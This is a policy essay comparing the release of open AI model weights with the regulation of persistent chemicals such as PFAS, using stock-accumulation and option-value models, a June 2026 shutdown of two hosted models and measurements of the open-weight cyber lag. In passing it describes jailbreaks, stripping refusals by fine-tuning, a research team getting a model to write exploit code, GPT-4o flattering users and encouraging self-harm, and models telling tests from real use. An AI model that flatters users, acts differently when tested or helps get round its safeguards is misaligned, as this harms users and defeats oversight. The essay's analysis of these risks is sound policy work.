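# Regulating the Release of Open AI Model Weights: Lessons from Persistent Pollutants

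## Open weights, persistent chemicals and the problem of withdrawal

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. A developer who publishes them cannot take them back, because every download is a complete working copy. Regulators have little experience with AI products of this kind, but they have long dealt with industrial chemicals that stay in soil, water and human blood for decades after factories stop making them. Several laws and treaties now govern these chemicals, and together they could serve as a template for a rule on which weights a developer may publish and on what conditions.

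### What a developer gives up by publishing

A language model stored on disk is almost entirely a long list of numbers, called weights. According to NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, training on many examples sets the values of the weights, which then determine how the model responds to a user's text.

A developer can let people use a trained model in two ways. It can offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on its own computers and taking requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which other programs send requests). Or it can post the weights for download. People often call downloadable models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" because most such releases leave out the training data and the tools used for training.

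The provider of a hosted model handles every request, so it can look for abuse, close accounts, replace the model with a corrected version or shut it down. It can also add safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others are outside the weights, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block suspicious ones. Users regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards, but the provider can respond to them.

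Once a model's weights are published, anyone running it on a private machine can leave off external safeguards such as filters, a step that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) regard as trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove. This is usually done through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model a new language or a specialist trade, but others have already used it to remove refusals from thousands of open-weight text models. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removal laborious. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which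 common, harmless training data eroded a model's safety training.

A derivative model is one that someone makes by modifying, compressing or further training released weights, and derivatives multiply fast. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, by Alibaba's own count, the Chinese company had released more than 460 open models in its Qwen family and other people had made over 300,000 derivatives from them. Alibaba cannot remotely disable those copies. If it finds a fault in an original model, it can publish a corrected version, but the fix works only where people choose to install it.

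Taking down a model's weights does little about the copies people have already downloaded. NTIA observes that people can go on sharing those copies after Hugging Face, the main website for distributing models, has removed the weights. The French company Mistral AI first released the weights of its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no one party controls it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month at the time of the comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also calls the sharing of weights irreversible.

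Copies of released weights are hard to withdraw, but what people can do with them can be easier to limit. The largest models need data-centre hardware, which most users have to rent, and NTIA treats model size as a factor in how well takedown requests work. Because of these hardware needs, Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the added misuse risk from frontier open weights. Authorities have no comparable way to limit the use of a model small enough to run on a laptop.

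The features that make open weights hard to govern are also the reason people want them. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, which an API rarely allows, and speakers of languages that the big companies neglect can adapt one for themselves. Tse and colleagues list these benefits, along with more competition and less dependence on a few suppliers. Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models, so one would expect it to be generous about benefits. They also say bluntly that a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse an open release.

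### The June 2026 shutdown of two hosted models

An episode from 2026 shows how much control a provider keeps over a hosted model. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

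Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a directive from the US government. The Commerce Department now required a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown within hours.

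Researchers at Amazon had prompted this by finding a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the finding minor. In its tests, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. This was an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what is already posed by substitutes, meaning other models or routes that give a user much the same capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The official case is hard to judge because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no specifics about the security concern.

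Whoever was right, there was time to resolve the dispute while the models were off. During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

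If Anthropic had instead published the weights on June 9, people would have been downloading and copying them for three days by the time the letter arrived. The company could have deleted its own files and asked Hugging Face to do the same, but copies already downloaded, including those in other countries, would have remained. The new classifier would not have helped either, because it sits between the user and the model, and a downloaded copy would run without it.

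The episode also shows a drawback of hosting. Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak, and those people lost access for nearly three weeks. Nobody could have cut off the users of an open-weight model in this way, and many of them choose one for that reason. The value of a power to withdraw a model depends on the judgement of whoever holds it. Still, a mistaken shutdown can be reversed, unlike a mistaken release of weights.

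### Chemicals that outlast their production

PFAS are a family of thousands of very persistent fluorinated chemicals, which the press calls forever chemicals. DeWitt, Goldenman and colleagues note in *Emerging toxicological awareness of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (2025) that many of them resist breakdown both in the environment and in the body, and so have long half-lives (the time in which half of a substance breaks down). This persistence is one of the reasons manufacturers chose PFAS for so many products.

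A 2026 essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, summarises the history of PFAS. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont realised that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats, and they later found evidence of links to birth defects and prostate cancer. The company suppressed the evidence. PFAS went into raincoats and food packaging, and from there into water supplies and people's blood. Public research took decades to catch up, and by then the chemicals were already everywhere.

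In August 2025, New Jersey settled with DuPont and two related companies for $875 million over PFAS contamination. Center for Earth Ethics' *A World Contaminated* points out that such money cannot undo exposure or remove chemicals that will stay in soils and waterways for decades. PCBs, an older family of industrial chemicals, have left a similar clean-up task.

In this history, the evidence of harm came late and the substance persisted. ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, argues from this that a highly persistent chemical is a hazard even without proof that it is toxic, because no laboratory test runs long enough to show the effects of decades of exposure. EU law has gone some way towards this position by creating a category for very persistent and very bioaccumulative substances that requires no proof of toxicity.

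Open weights pose a similar timing problem. NTIA points out that most research on what capable models can do uses models that have already been released. This research provides a baseline but cannot measure in advance what the next release will add. Evidence strong enough to justify withholding a set of weights might therefore appear only after the developer has published them.

Most of the precedents come from four regimes for regulating chemicals. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) requires companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical, and lets the agency restrict chemicals already on the market. The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 requires companies to register the chemicals they manufacture or import in quantity and supply data on their hazards, under the principle of "no data, no market". The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty, commits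 its members to eliminate or restrict listed persistent organic pollutants (POPs), which are carbon-based chemicals that resist breakdown, build up in living things, travel far and cause harm. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, many of which stay in the atmosphere for decades. TSCA and REACH place duties directly on companies, while the two treaties bind states, which must then pass their own rules.

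### Comparisons already in print

A few people have already compared AI with persistent substances. The best-known comparison comes from Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, who was likening AI to asbestos by 2019. The Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019) reports his remark at a medical conference that AI turns up all over the place though nobody chose to install it, and that any ill effects may be discovered when the AI is already too hard to remove.

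Zittrain repeated the asbestos comparison in The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), this time in answer to a question about AI companies that no longer open-source their models. Zittrain did not take a side, saying that if a technology can do great harm, it may be bad for everybody to have it, but it may also be bad for a few companies to have it while everyone else is subject to it. The asbestos remark came at the end of the answer, and Zittrain's example was an airline's online chat in which a customer cannot tell how much of the agent is human. That concern is about AI hidden inside other products, and it applies to hosted models as much as to published ones. Asbestos is hard to remove because it is built into walls, whereas published weights are hard to remove because anyone can copy them, so they may need a different remedy.

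The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* develops its comparison much further. It focuses mainly on harm that builds up slowly, as when software for sorting job applicants ranks certain people a little lower every time, so that no single decision looks like an injury. Drawing on the history of chemical regulation, it argues that officials should separate the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of how much risk to accept, a principle taken from a 1983 US National Research Council report that regulators know as the Red Book. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the list of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while AI models keep proliferating and small changes can alter how safe a model is. This objection applies more strongly to open weights than to AI in general, since anybody can change a model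 whose weights are open.

The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025) is also about a society that becomes entangled with AI before it understands the harm. It features Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought chemical companies over PFAS for nearly three decades.

*Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020), an older blog post presented as a thought experiment, deals more directly with legal mechanisms. It applies the REACH approach to uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. Companies would register their systems, test them by agreed methods, document their safety, and share data and costs. After a period, trained models might become available for others to reuse, much as other manufacturers may eventually make a medicine. The post presents open release as a public benefit at the end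 of the process, but a regulator worried about irreversible publication would need to scrutinise that step most closely.

The published comparisons mostly concern diffuse harm from AI in general, and none works out a rule for publishing weights. Tse and colleagues report that there are no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models yet, and no consensus on how to manage the risks of these models. Whether AI as a whole resembles a pollutant is too broad a question to help with this. It is more useful to ask which parts of TSCA, REACH, the Stockholm Convention and the Montreal Protocol would still work when the product is a file that anyone can copy and change.

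## Comparing released weights with persistent chemicals

Chemical laws suit persistent chemicals because factories make them in measurable quantities, they build up over years, and their flow into the environment slows when a government restricts production. Released weights share only some of these properties. The published comparisons do not go property by property, so the verdicts in the last column below are inferences from separate research on chemicals and on weights.

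| Property | Persistent chemicals | Published weights | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-lives run from months to centuries, and the stock shrinks slowly once emissions stop | A copy does not decay, and one surviving copy can replace all the others | Close, with weights the harder case |
| Spread | Air, water and food chains carry them far from any factory | Downloads cross borders at once, and distance does not dilute them | Close, though somebody has to want a copy |
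| Accumulation | Concentrations rise while emissions exceed breakdown | Published models pile up, but extra copies of one model matter less | Partial |
| Transformation | Many turn into other persistent chemicals, by fairly predictable chemistry | People make derivatives, which can be more capable than the original | Partial |
| Route to harm | Exposure, which the victim rarely chooses | Mostly somebody's decision to misuse a model | Poor |
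| Detectability | Laboratories can find traces once they know what to look for | Publication is conspicuous, private copies and private use are not | Poor |
| Number of sources | Many factories, products and waste sites | A few developers of the largest models, then everyone with a copy | Changes at the moment of release |
| Benefits | Durability is often what makes the product work | Permanence frees users from dependence on a supplier | Close |

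### How a stock builds up

Environmental chemists describe accumulation with a mass balance, in which the change in a stock equals what enters minus what leaves. Let M be the mass of a chemical in the environment, E the amount emitted each year and k the rate at which the chemical breaks down. Then:

dM/dt = E − kM

The loss rate k equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the half-life. Losses grow with the stock M, so under constant emissions E, the stock rises until losses equal emissions. At this steady state, dM/dt is zero and M equals E/k.

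Suppose a factory emits one tonne of a chemical a year. If the chemical has a half-life of one year, the decay rate k is 0.693 and the stock settles at about 1.4 tonnes. With a half-life of fifty years, k is about 0.014 and the stock settles at about 72 tonnes. The second chemical takes much longer to reach its settled level. After ten years its stock is only 9.3 tonnes, but that is nearly everything the factory has emitted. If the factory closes once the stocks have settled, 1.4 kilograms of the first chemical and 63 tonnes of the second remain ten years later.

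In *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) ran a fuller version of this model with separate compartments for air, surface ocean and soil. They compared hypothetical chemicals with half-lives of 2 days and 2,000 days. Under equal, constant emissions, the short-lived chemicals reached a steady state in 20 days. The long-lived ones took between 33 and 48.5 years, and their stocks ended up roughly 550 to 600 times larger. This ratio was smaller than the 1,000-fold difference in half-lives because some of the long-lived chemical moved out of the modelled compartments into the deep ocean, the stratosphere and deep soil.

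In a second run, emissions rose for ten years and then fell for ten. The concentration of the short-lived chemical rose and fell with them. The long-lived chemical kept building up for more than four years after emissions peaked, and some of it remained long after they stopped.

To apply the equation to weights, let M be the number of working copies of a model, E the copies its developer hands out each year and k the rate at which copies disappear. People delete files and disks fail, so k is a little above zero. But anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost, which no chemical allows. Adding a copying rate, c, gives:

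dM/dt = E + (c − k)M

Whenever c is larger than k, the stock grows even if the developer reduces E to zero the day after publication. This is only an illustration, not based on download data, and in practice growth would slow as people who wanted a copy got one. But it shows where the chemical precedent fails. A production ban lowers E, and the stock of a chemical then shrinks at the rate k, however slowly. Lowering E has almost no effect once a model is public, so regulating E effectively means regulating the first release.

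Removing a model from Hugging Face or GitHub does not delete existing copies, but Bengio and colleagues regard it as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. They recommend no particular policy, and they discuss the benefits of releasing a model at length as well as the irreversibility of doing so.

The number of copies is a poor measure of risk, because a single copy of a dangerous model might do far more damage than a million copies of a harmless one. The mass balance fits better if M is the number of different models in circulation and E is the rate at which developers publish new ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. Old models mostly remain available. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add up to a substantial increase in risk even if the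 marginal risk of each one looks acceptable. A rule that compares each new model only with those already public could miss this increase, much as a factory's yearly emissions can look small next to the existing stock of a pollutant.

Use of a model can decline even while it remains available. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, which suggests that many users switch to newer models quickly. This limits everyday misuse of old models, but it does little to stop a determined person for whom an old model is good enough.

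### The case for acting on persistence alone

Cousins and colleagues conclude from their model and the history of pollutants that high persistence should be sufficient grounds for regulating a chemical, even if nobody has shown that it is toxic or builds up in living things. They call this the "P-sufficient approach", with P for persistence. They roughly define high persistence as a half-life of more than six months in at least one medium, such as soil or water, and leave the legal cut-off for later.

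They argue that no set of tests can rule out every harm from a chemical, because a chemical can cause harm in an unlimited number of ways. If a chemical turns out to be harmful, a ban soon ends the contamination if the chemical is short-lived, but contamination from a persistent chemical continues for years or decades after the ban, and clean-up is feasible only at the worst sites. As long as a persistent chemical is still being emitted, its concentration rises and becomes more likely to cross an unknown threshold.

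In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock concluded that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard", but these gases turned out to destroy the ozone layer. PCBs went into production in 1929, and their contamination may have cost the European Union as much as €75 billion between 1971 and 2018. *Is Persistence a Hazard?* (Scheringer and Cousins, 2026) adds the example of PFOA, one of the best-studied PFAS. West Virginia's 2002 guideline for drinking water was 150 micrograms per litre, while the later federal limit is 4 nanograms per litre, which is 37,500 times lower.

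These cases show that the danger is real, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. Cousins and colleagues argue that because many known persistent chemicals have caused serious damage, others very probably will too. But scientists study persistent chemicals most closely when they have already caused harm, so the known cases may overstate the risk from the rest.

Cousins, DeWitt and colleagues (2020), in *The high persistence of PFAS is sufficient for their management*, apply the argument to a whole family of chemicals. They concede that calling every PFAS toxic and bioaccumulative would be an overgeneralisation. But the vast majority either do not break down or break down into other PFAS. More than 4,700 may have been on the world market, and they consider it unfeasible to produce a full hazard profile of each one. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency was running rapid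 laboratory tests on 150.

EU regulators have moved some way in this direction. According to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026), the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee decided in March 2026 that PFAS should be treated as having no reliably safe level of exposure, so that emissions serve as a proxy for risk. The committee based its concern on persistence combined with other properties, such as mobility and toxicity, that vary among PFAS. Its opinion is not law. A second committee was due to give its final view on costs and benefits by the end of 2026, after which the European Commission planned to propose the restriction.

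### Objections, and what carries over to weights

*The PFAS Conundrum* (Hanekamp, Bergkamp and colleagues, 2025) argues that persistence is a physical and chemical property and implies nothing about toxicity. It holds that regulators need data on both bioaccumulation and toxicity before they can call a persistent chemical hazardous, and that most PFAS lack such data. Without them, it argues, nobody can know whether a growing stock will ever reach a harmful level. The paper adds that some PFAS degrade easily. It also raises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks of its own.

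Scheringer and Cousins reply that nearly all organic chemicals other than polymers are toxic at some dose, and that persistence increases the dose. This is a good answer for chemicals that enter living cells, and it depends on biology more than the rest of the argument does.

Critics also point out that sand and rocks are persistent. Cousins and colleagues answered in 2020 that PFAS are synthetic, that factories keep adding to the stock, and that organisms can often absorb them.

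A panel of 15 experts took a position between the two sides. SciPinion's *International Panel of Experts Provides Guidance on Key Questions in Risk Assessment* (2022) discloses that the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, funded the panel's report. According to Food Packaging Forum's *How to group PFAS*, most members rejected persistence as a substitute for evidence of risk and as a basis for health limits. They did not agree on its wider use, but persistence had the most support as a basis for restricting manufacture and use. An industry slide presentation, *Industry Stewardship Efforts* (2024), cites the panel's finding on health risk and calls class-based regulation of PFAS "unscientific and inappropriate". Since Cousins and colleagues want to restrict manufacture and use, the panel was closer to their position than the slides imply.

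Much of the argument about ignorance also applies to weights. Nobody can list everything that a capable model might help a person do, and Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The argument about reversal applies more strongly to weights than to chemicals, since a government can dig up contaminated soil but cannot recall every copy of a model. The claim that harm becomes more likely as concentrations rise does not apply, because copies of a model do not add up to a toxic dose.

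Persistence also doesn't distinguish between models. Cousins and colleagues defend their approach partly by arguing that it would affect only a small subset of the organic chemicals on the market. All published weights persist, so a rule based on persistence alone would cover all 200,000 models on Hugging Face. Even among the ten most downloaded, Özcan and colleagues found that some were about 400 times larger than others, and size roughly indicates what a model can do. Most small models are more like sand than PFAS, in that they persist but pose little danger. Persistence is a good reason to assess a model before publication, but a regulator needs evidence of the model's capabilities to decide how demanding that assessment should be.

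Scheringer and Cousins want manufacturers to design products that degrade into harmless substances after use, as a few fluorinated surfactants already do, though *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals* acknowledges that a chemical sometimes has to persist in order to work. AI developers have no equivalent remedy, because anyone running a model's weights on their own machine could remove a program that enforced an expiry date. Users also choose open weights partly because they are permanent.

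### Harm through people's choices

PFAS harm people who drink contaminated water, whether or not anyone intended it, while a weights file harms no one until somebody runs it. Most of the serious harms that worry regulators, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, also require a person with a motive, some skill and other resources.

*The Dose Makes the Poison*, a toxicology review, explains that the body eliminates persistent chemicals slowly, which makes chronic exposure more likely. For many chemicals, regulators can estimate a level below which harm is unlikely and set a limit there. Weights have no comparable limit because no number of copies is safe or unsafe in itself. The EU risk committee treats PFAS as having no safe threshold and uses emissions as a proxy for risk, which is a better guide for weights than an ordinary concentration limit. The comparison is still imperfect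 because a factory can cut its emissions by 90%, but a developer cannot reduce the risk proportionally by publishing only part of a model's weights.

Harm from released weights depends on people's decisions, so governments can intervene at points other than the release. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Users who do remove them may still need something besides the model to cause harm. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and network operators can fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. There is little evidence yet on how well such measures work against misuse of AI. Legal conditions on use are weaker still. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited it.

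Human choice can also make matters worse, because an attacker can look for the weakest target, while a chemical spreads regardless of where it will do the most damage. Some people have no more choice about a model than about their water supply. Job applicants, for example, may never learn that a flawed open-weight model ranked them. Such cases resemble exposure to a pollutant much more than deliberate misuse does.

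Copies of a model are also harder to detect than persistent chemicals. Scientists began to find CFCs in the atmosphere only after the invention of the electron capture detector, which is sensitive to tiny traces. Laboratories can now detect some PFAS at parts per quadrillion, although Hanekamp and colleagues stress the large uncertainties in complex samples such as food and soil. Regulators can use such measurements to trace a pollutant towards its source or check whether a ban is working. No instrument can sample the world's private computers for copies of a model. Bengio and colleagues warn that legitimate and malicious uses can be difficult to tell apart, even when a regulator knows that someone is running a model.

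Regulators are in a much better position before weights are published. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it and a regulator can identify most of them. PFAS regulators, by contrast, have to deal with thousands of substances in products from frying pans to firefighting foam. Once a leading model's weights are released, anyone with a copy could distribute them.

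### Whether old models become less dangerous

A published model may become less dangerous as the world around it changes, even though the file stays the same, whereas a PCB molecule stays just as toxic when chemists invent something newer. An old model is less useful to an attacker once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Defenders may also have access to stronger closed models, since open ones have generally lagged behind. The danger of cyberattacks using a particular model could therefore fall over time, at least for organisations that install their updates.

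This protection varies by type of harm. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen still work after a better model is released. They become less dangerous if vaccines improve or DNA suppliers refuse suspicious orders, but both require deliberate effort. Bengio and colleagues consider the overall balance between attack and defence uncertain, so a regulator cannot assume that waiting will make a model safe.

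Hardware is a second limit. It is expensive to run thousands of copies of a very large model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for a campaign of fraud or hacking. Cost is a much smaller obstacle for someone who can rent a server and needs only a few hours of help with one dangerous project. Costs also fall as chips get cheaper and people compress models to run on smaller machines.

However, later techniques can draw new abilities from old weights. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training, meaning techniques applied after a model's initial training. One such technique lets a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In early 2025, researchers released s1, a set of about a thousand worked examples of step-by-step reasoning that people could use to cheaply train an existing open model to reason at length.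 Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B, a model suitable for this training, in July 2024, so tests at its release could not have measured the abilities that s1 would later make possible.

Chemical law has dealt with a milder version of this problem. Some PFAS, such as the fluorotelomer alcohols, change in the environment into acids that hardly break down. REACH counts these end products when it assesses persistence. Some other jurisdictions do not, and Cousins and colleagues complained in 2020 that this gave manufacturers some basis for claiming that not all PFAS are persistent. A release rule based only on the original weights would have a similar gap. It would also be harder to close, because chemists can often predict what a compound will turn into, while what a model will become depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet.

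A model can become obsolete for one use while new methods make it more capable at another. An old model might lose most of its value for hacking well-maintained systems but become better at planning laboratory work. Its risk therefore has no fixed half-life, and an assessment made at release is at most an estimate of what the weights can do with the methods available then.

### Organisms as a closer match on copying

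Weights multiply more like living organisms than like chemicals. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, governs living modified organisms, which have new combinations of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. It defines a living organism by its ability to transfer or replicate genetic material. If a modified plant escapes from a field, it can multiply without further release, as in the equation with a copying rate, and it may cross with wild relatives to produce new variants. The protocol therefore applies its main control before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment. The importing country must receive notice and give its consent on the basis of a risk assessment, and it may refuse even if the science is uncertain. The comparison has limits because weights, unlike organisms,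 need people or their software to copy them. The protocol also relies on identifiable shipments between countries, whereas a developer who posts weights online makes them available almost everywhere at once.

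## Weighing a release that cannot be undone

Like the Cartagena Protocol, a rule on model weights needs to apply its main control before the first release. Regulators must still decide how much benefit to give up for the sake of caution. A regulator who held back every model until all doubt was gone would give up a great deal. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, starting with decisions about wild land. How much caution they recommend depends on what people can learn while they wait. For weights, the right amount of caution also depends on whether other developers wait.

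### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that someone could develop now or leave alone, when development is permanent and the value of leaving it alone is uncertain. If people may later learn what the land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this extra value of delaying an irreversible choice quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry developed the same idea that year. Even someone who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about average outcomes should value the chance to learn.

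OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate commitment:

QOV = E(wait) − max[E(develop now), E(preserve for good)]

Suppose that publishing a model's weights benefits society by 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and causes a loss of 70. Nobody can find out whether it is dangerous until period two. A developer who waits until then will know before deciding whether to publish.

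| Choice | Safe model (80%) | Dangerous model (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 − 70 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 8, compared with 6 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing. It gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but avoids the disastrous release. An ordinary cost-benefit test compares only publishing now with never publishing, so it favors publishing now. The quasi-option value is 8 − 6 = 2.

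The example also shows how much extra caution irreversibility justifies. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, publishing now is worth 20 − 70p and waiting is worth 10 − 10p. Under the ordinary test, publishing is justified if p is below about 29%. Once waiting is an option, publishing now is best only if p is below about 17%. The option to wait therefore lowers the tolerable risk by a little over two fifths, but it does not justify blocking every model that might conceivably do harm.

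The argument for delay also counts against a permanent ban, because waiting beats a permanent refusal by 8 to 0. The OECD chapter makes the general point that someone who waits can still choose preservation later, so waiting is better than permanent preservation whenever development might turn out to be the better choice.

The provider of a hosted model could switch it off on discovering the danger. If that prevented the loss, and hosting brought the same benefits as publishing, hosting would be worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. Hosting rarely brings the same benefits, because some users need privacy or a model that nobody can withdraw. But even with half the benefits, it would be worth 9 in this example, more than either publishing or waiting.

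This assumes that the answer arrives in period two. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would come with time, whether or not development went ahead. That assumption is doubtful for weights because, as NTIA observed, most research on what capable models can do uses models that are already public. Suppose waiting reveals the answer only with probability r. If no answer comes, publishing in period two is worth 10 − 14 = −4, so the developer should hold back and get 0. Waiting is then worth 8r, which beats publishing now only if r is more than three quarters. If nobody tests the model during the delay, r is zero and waiting has no option value.

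Estimates of quasi-option value in environmental policy vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for improvements.

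### When another developer may publish first

Preserving a forest works because the owner controls the forest. A developer who withholds a model controls only that model. Let q be the probability that, if the model is dangerous, another developer publishes an equivalent in period two. Society then gets the second-period benefit of 10 and the loss of 70 anyway, a net result of −60. The value of waiting becomes:

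0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × q × (10 − 70) = 8 − 12q

Publishing now is still worth 6, so even a fairly small chance of a rival release (q above one sixth) makes it better than waiting.

This result needs care because q depends partly on what developers and governments do. If the first developer's tests show that the model is dangerous and it shares them, rivals may hold back too. If every developer assumes that someone else will publish, they may all publish at once, and society gets 6 when joint restraint would have brought 8. The example also assumes that delay does not reduce the harm from a release. If defenders could use the extra time to cut the loss from a rival's release from 70 to 35, waiting would be worth 8 − 5q, and publishing would be better only when q exceeded two fifths.

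A rough guide to q is the frontier lag, the time from a closed model's release to that of an open-weight model that performs as well. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first measurement of this lag for hacking and other cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had shown 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

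AISI tested two models from Chinese developers, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It first gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest 8 required more than ten years of security experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

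The institute then used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI gives this comparison less weight because there are only a few ranges.

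The open models also cost less at advertised prices. A range run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so actual costs may differ. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers tried again.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The ranges lack active defenders, which makes them easier than a well-protected network, and the results don't cover other fields such as biology. The comparison also doesn't include the large jumps in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

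Other measurements broadly agree. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also placed GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities near those of Opus 4.6. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for Z.AI's later GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October. These groups use different tests, so the figures don't show a steady trend.

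A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart the models are in ability, since the same lag means a larger gap when the frontier moves fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in.

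For capabilities that closed models already have, a lag of about half a year suggests that q is high over any delay of a year or more. The lag is less informative about q for the developer of the leading open model, whose relevant rivals are other organisations both able and willing to publish weights. There may be only a few such organisations, and a rule that covered them all would lower q.

### Whom a delay holds back

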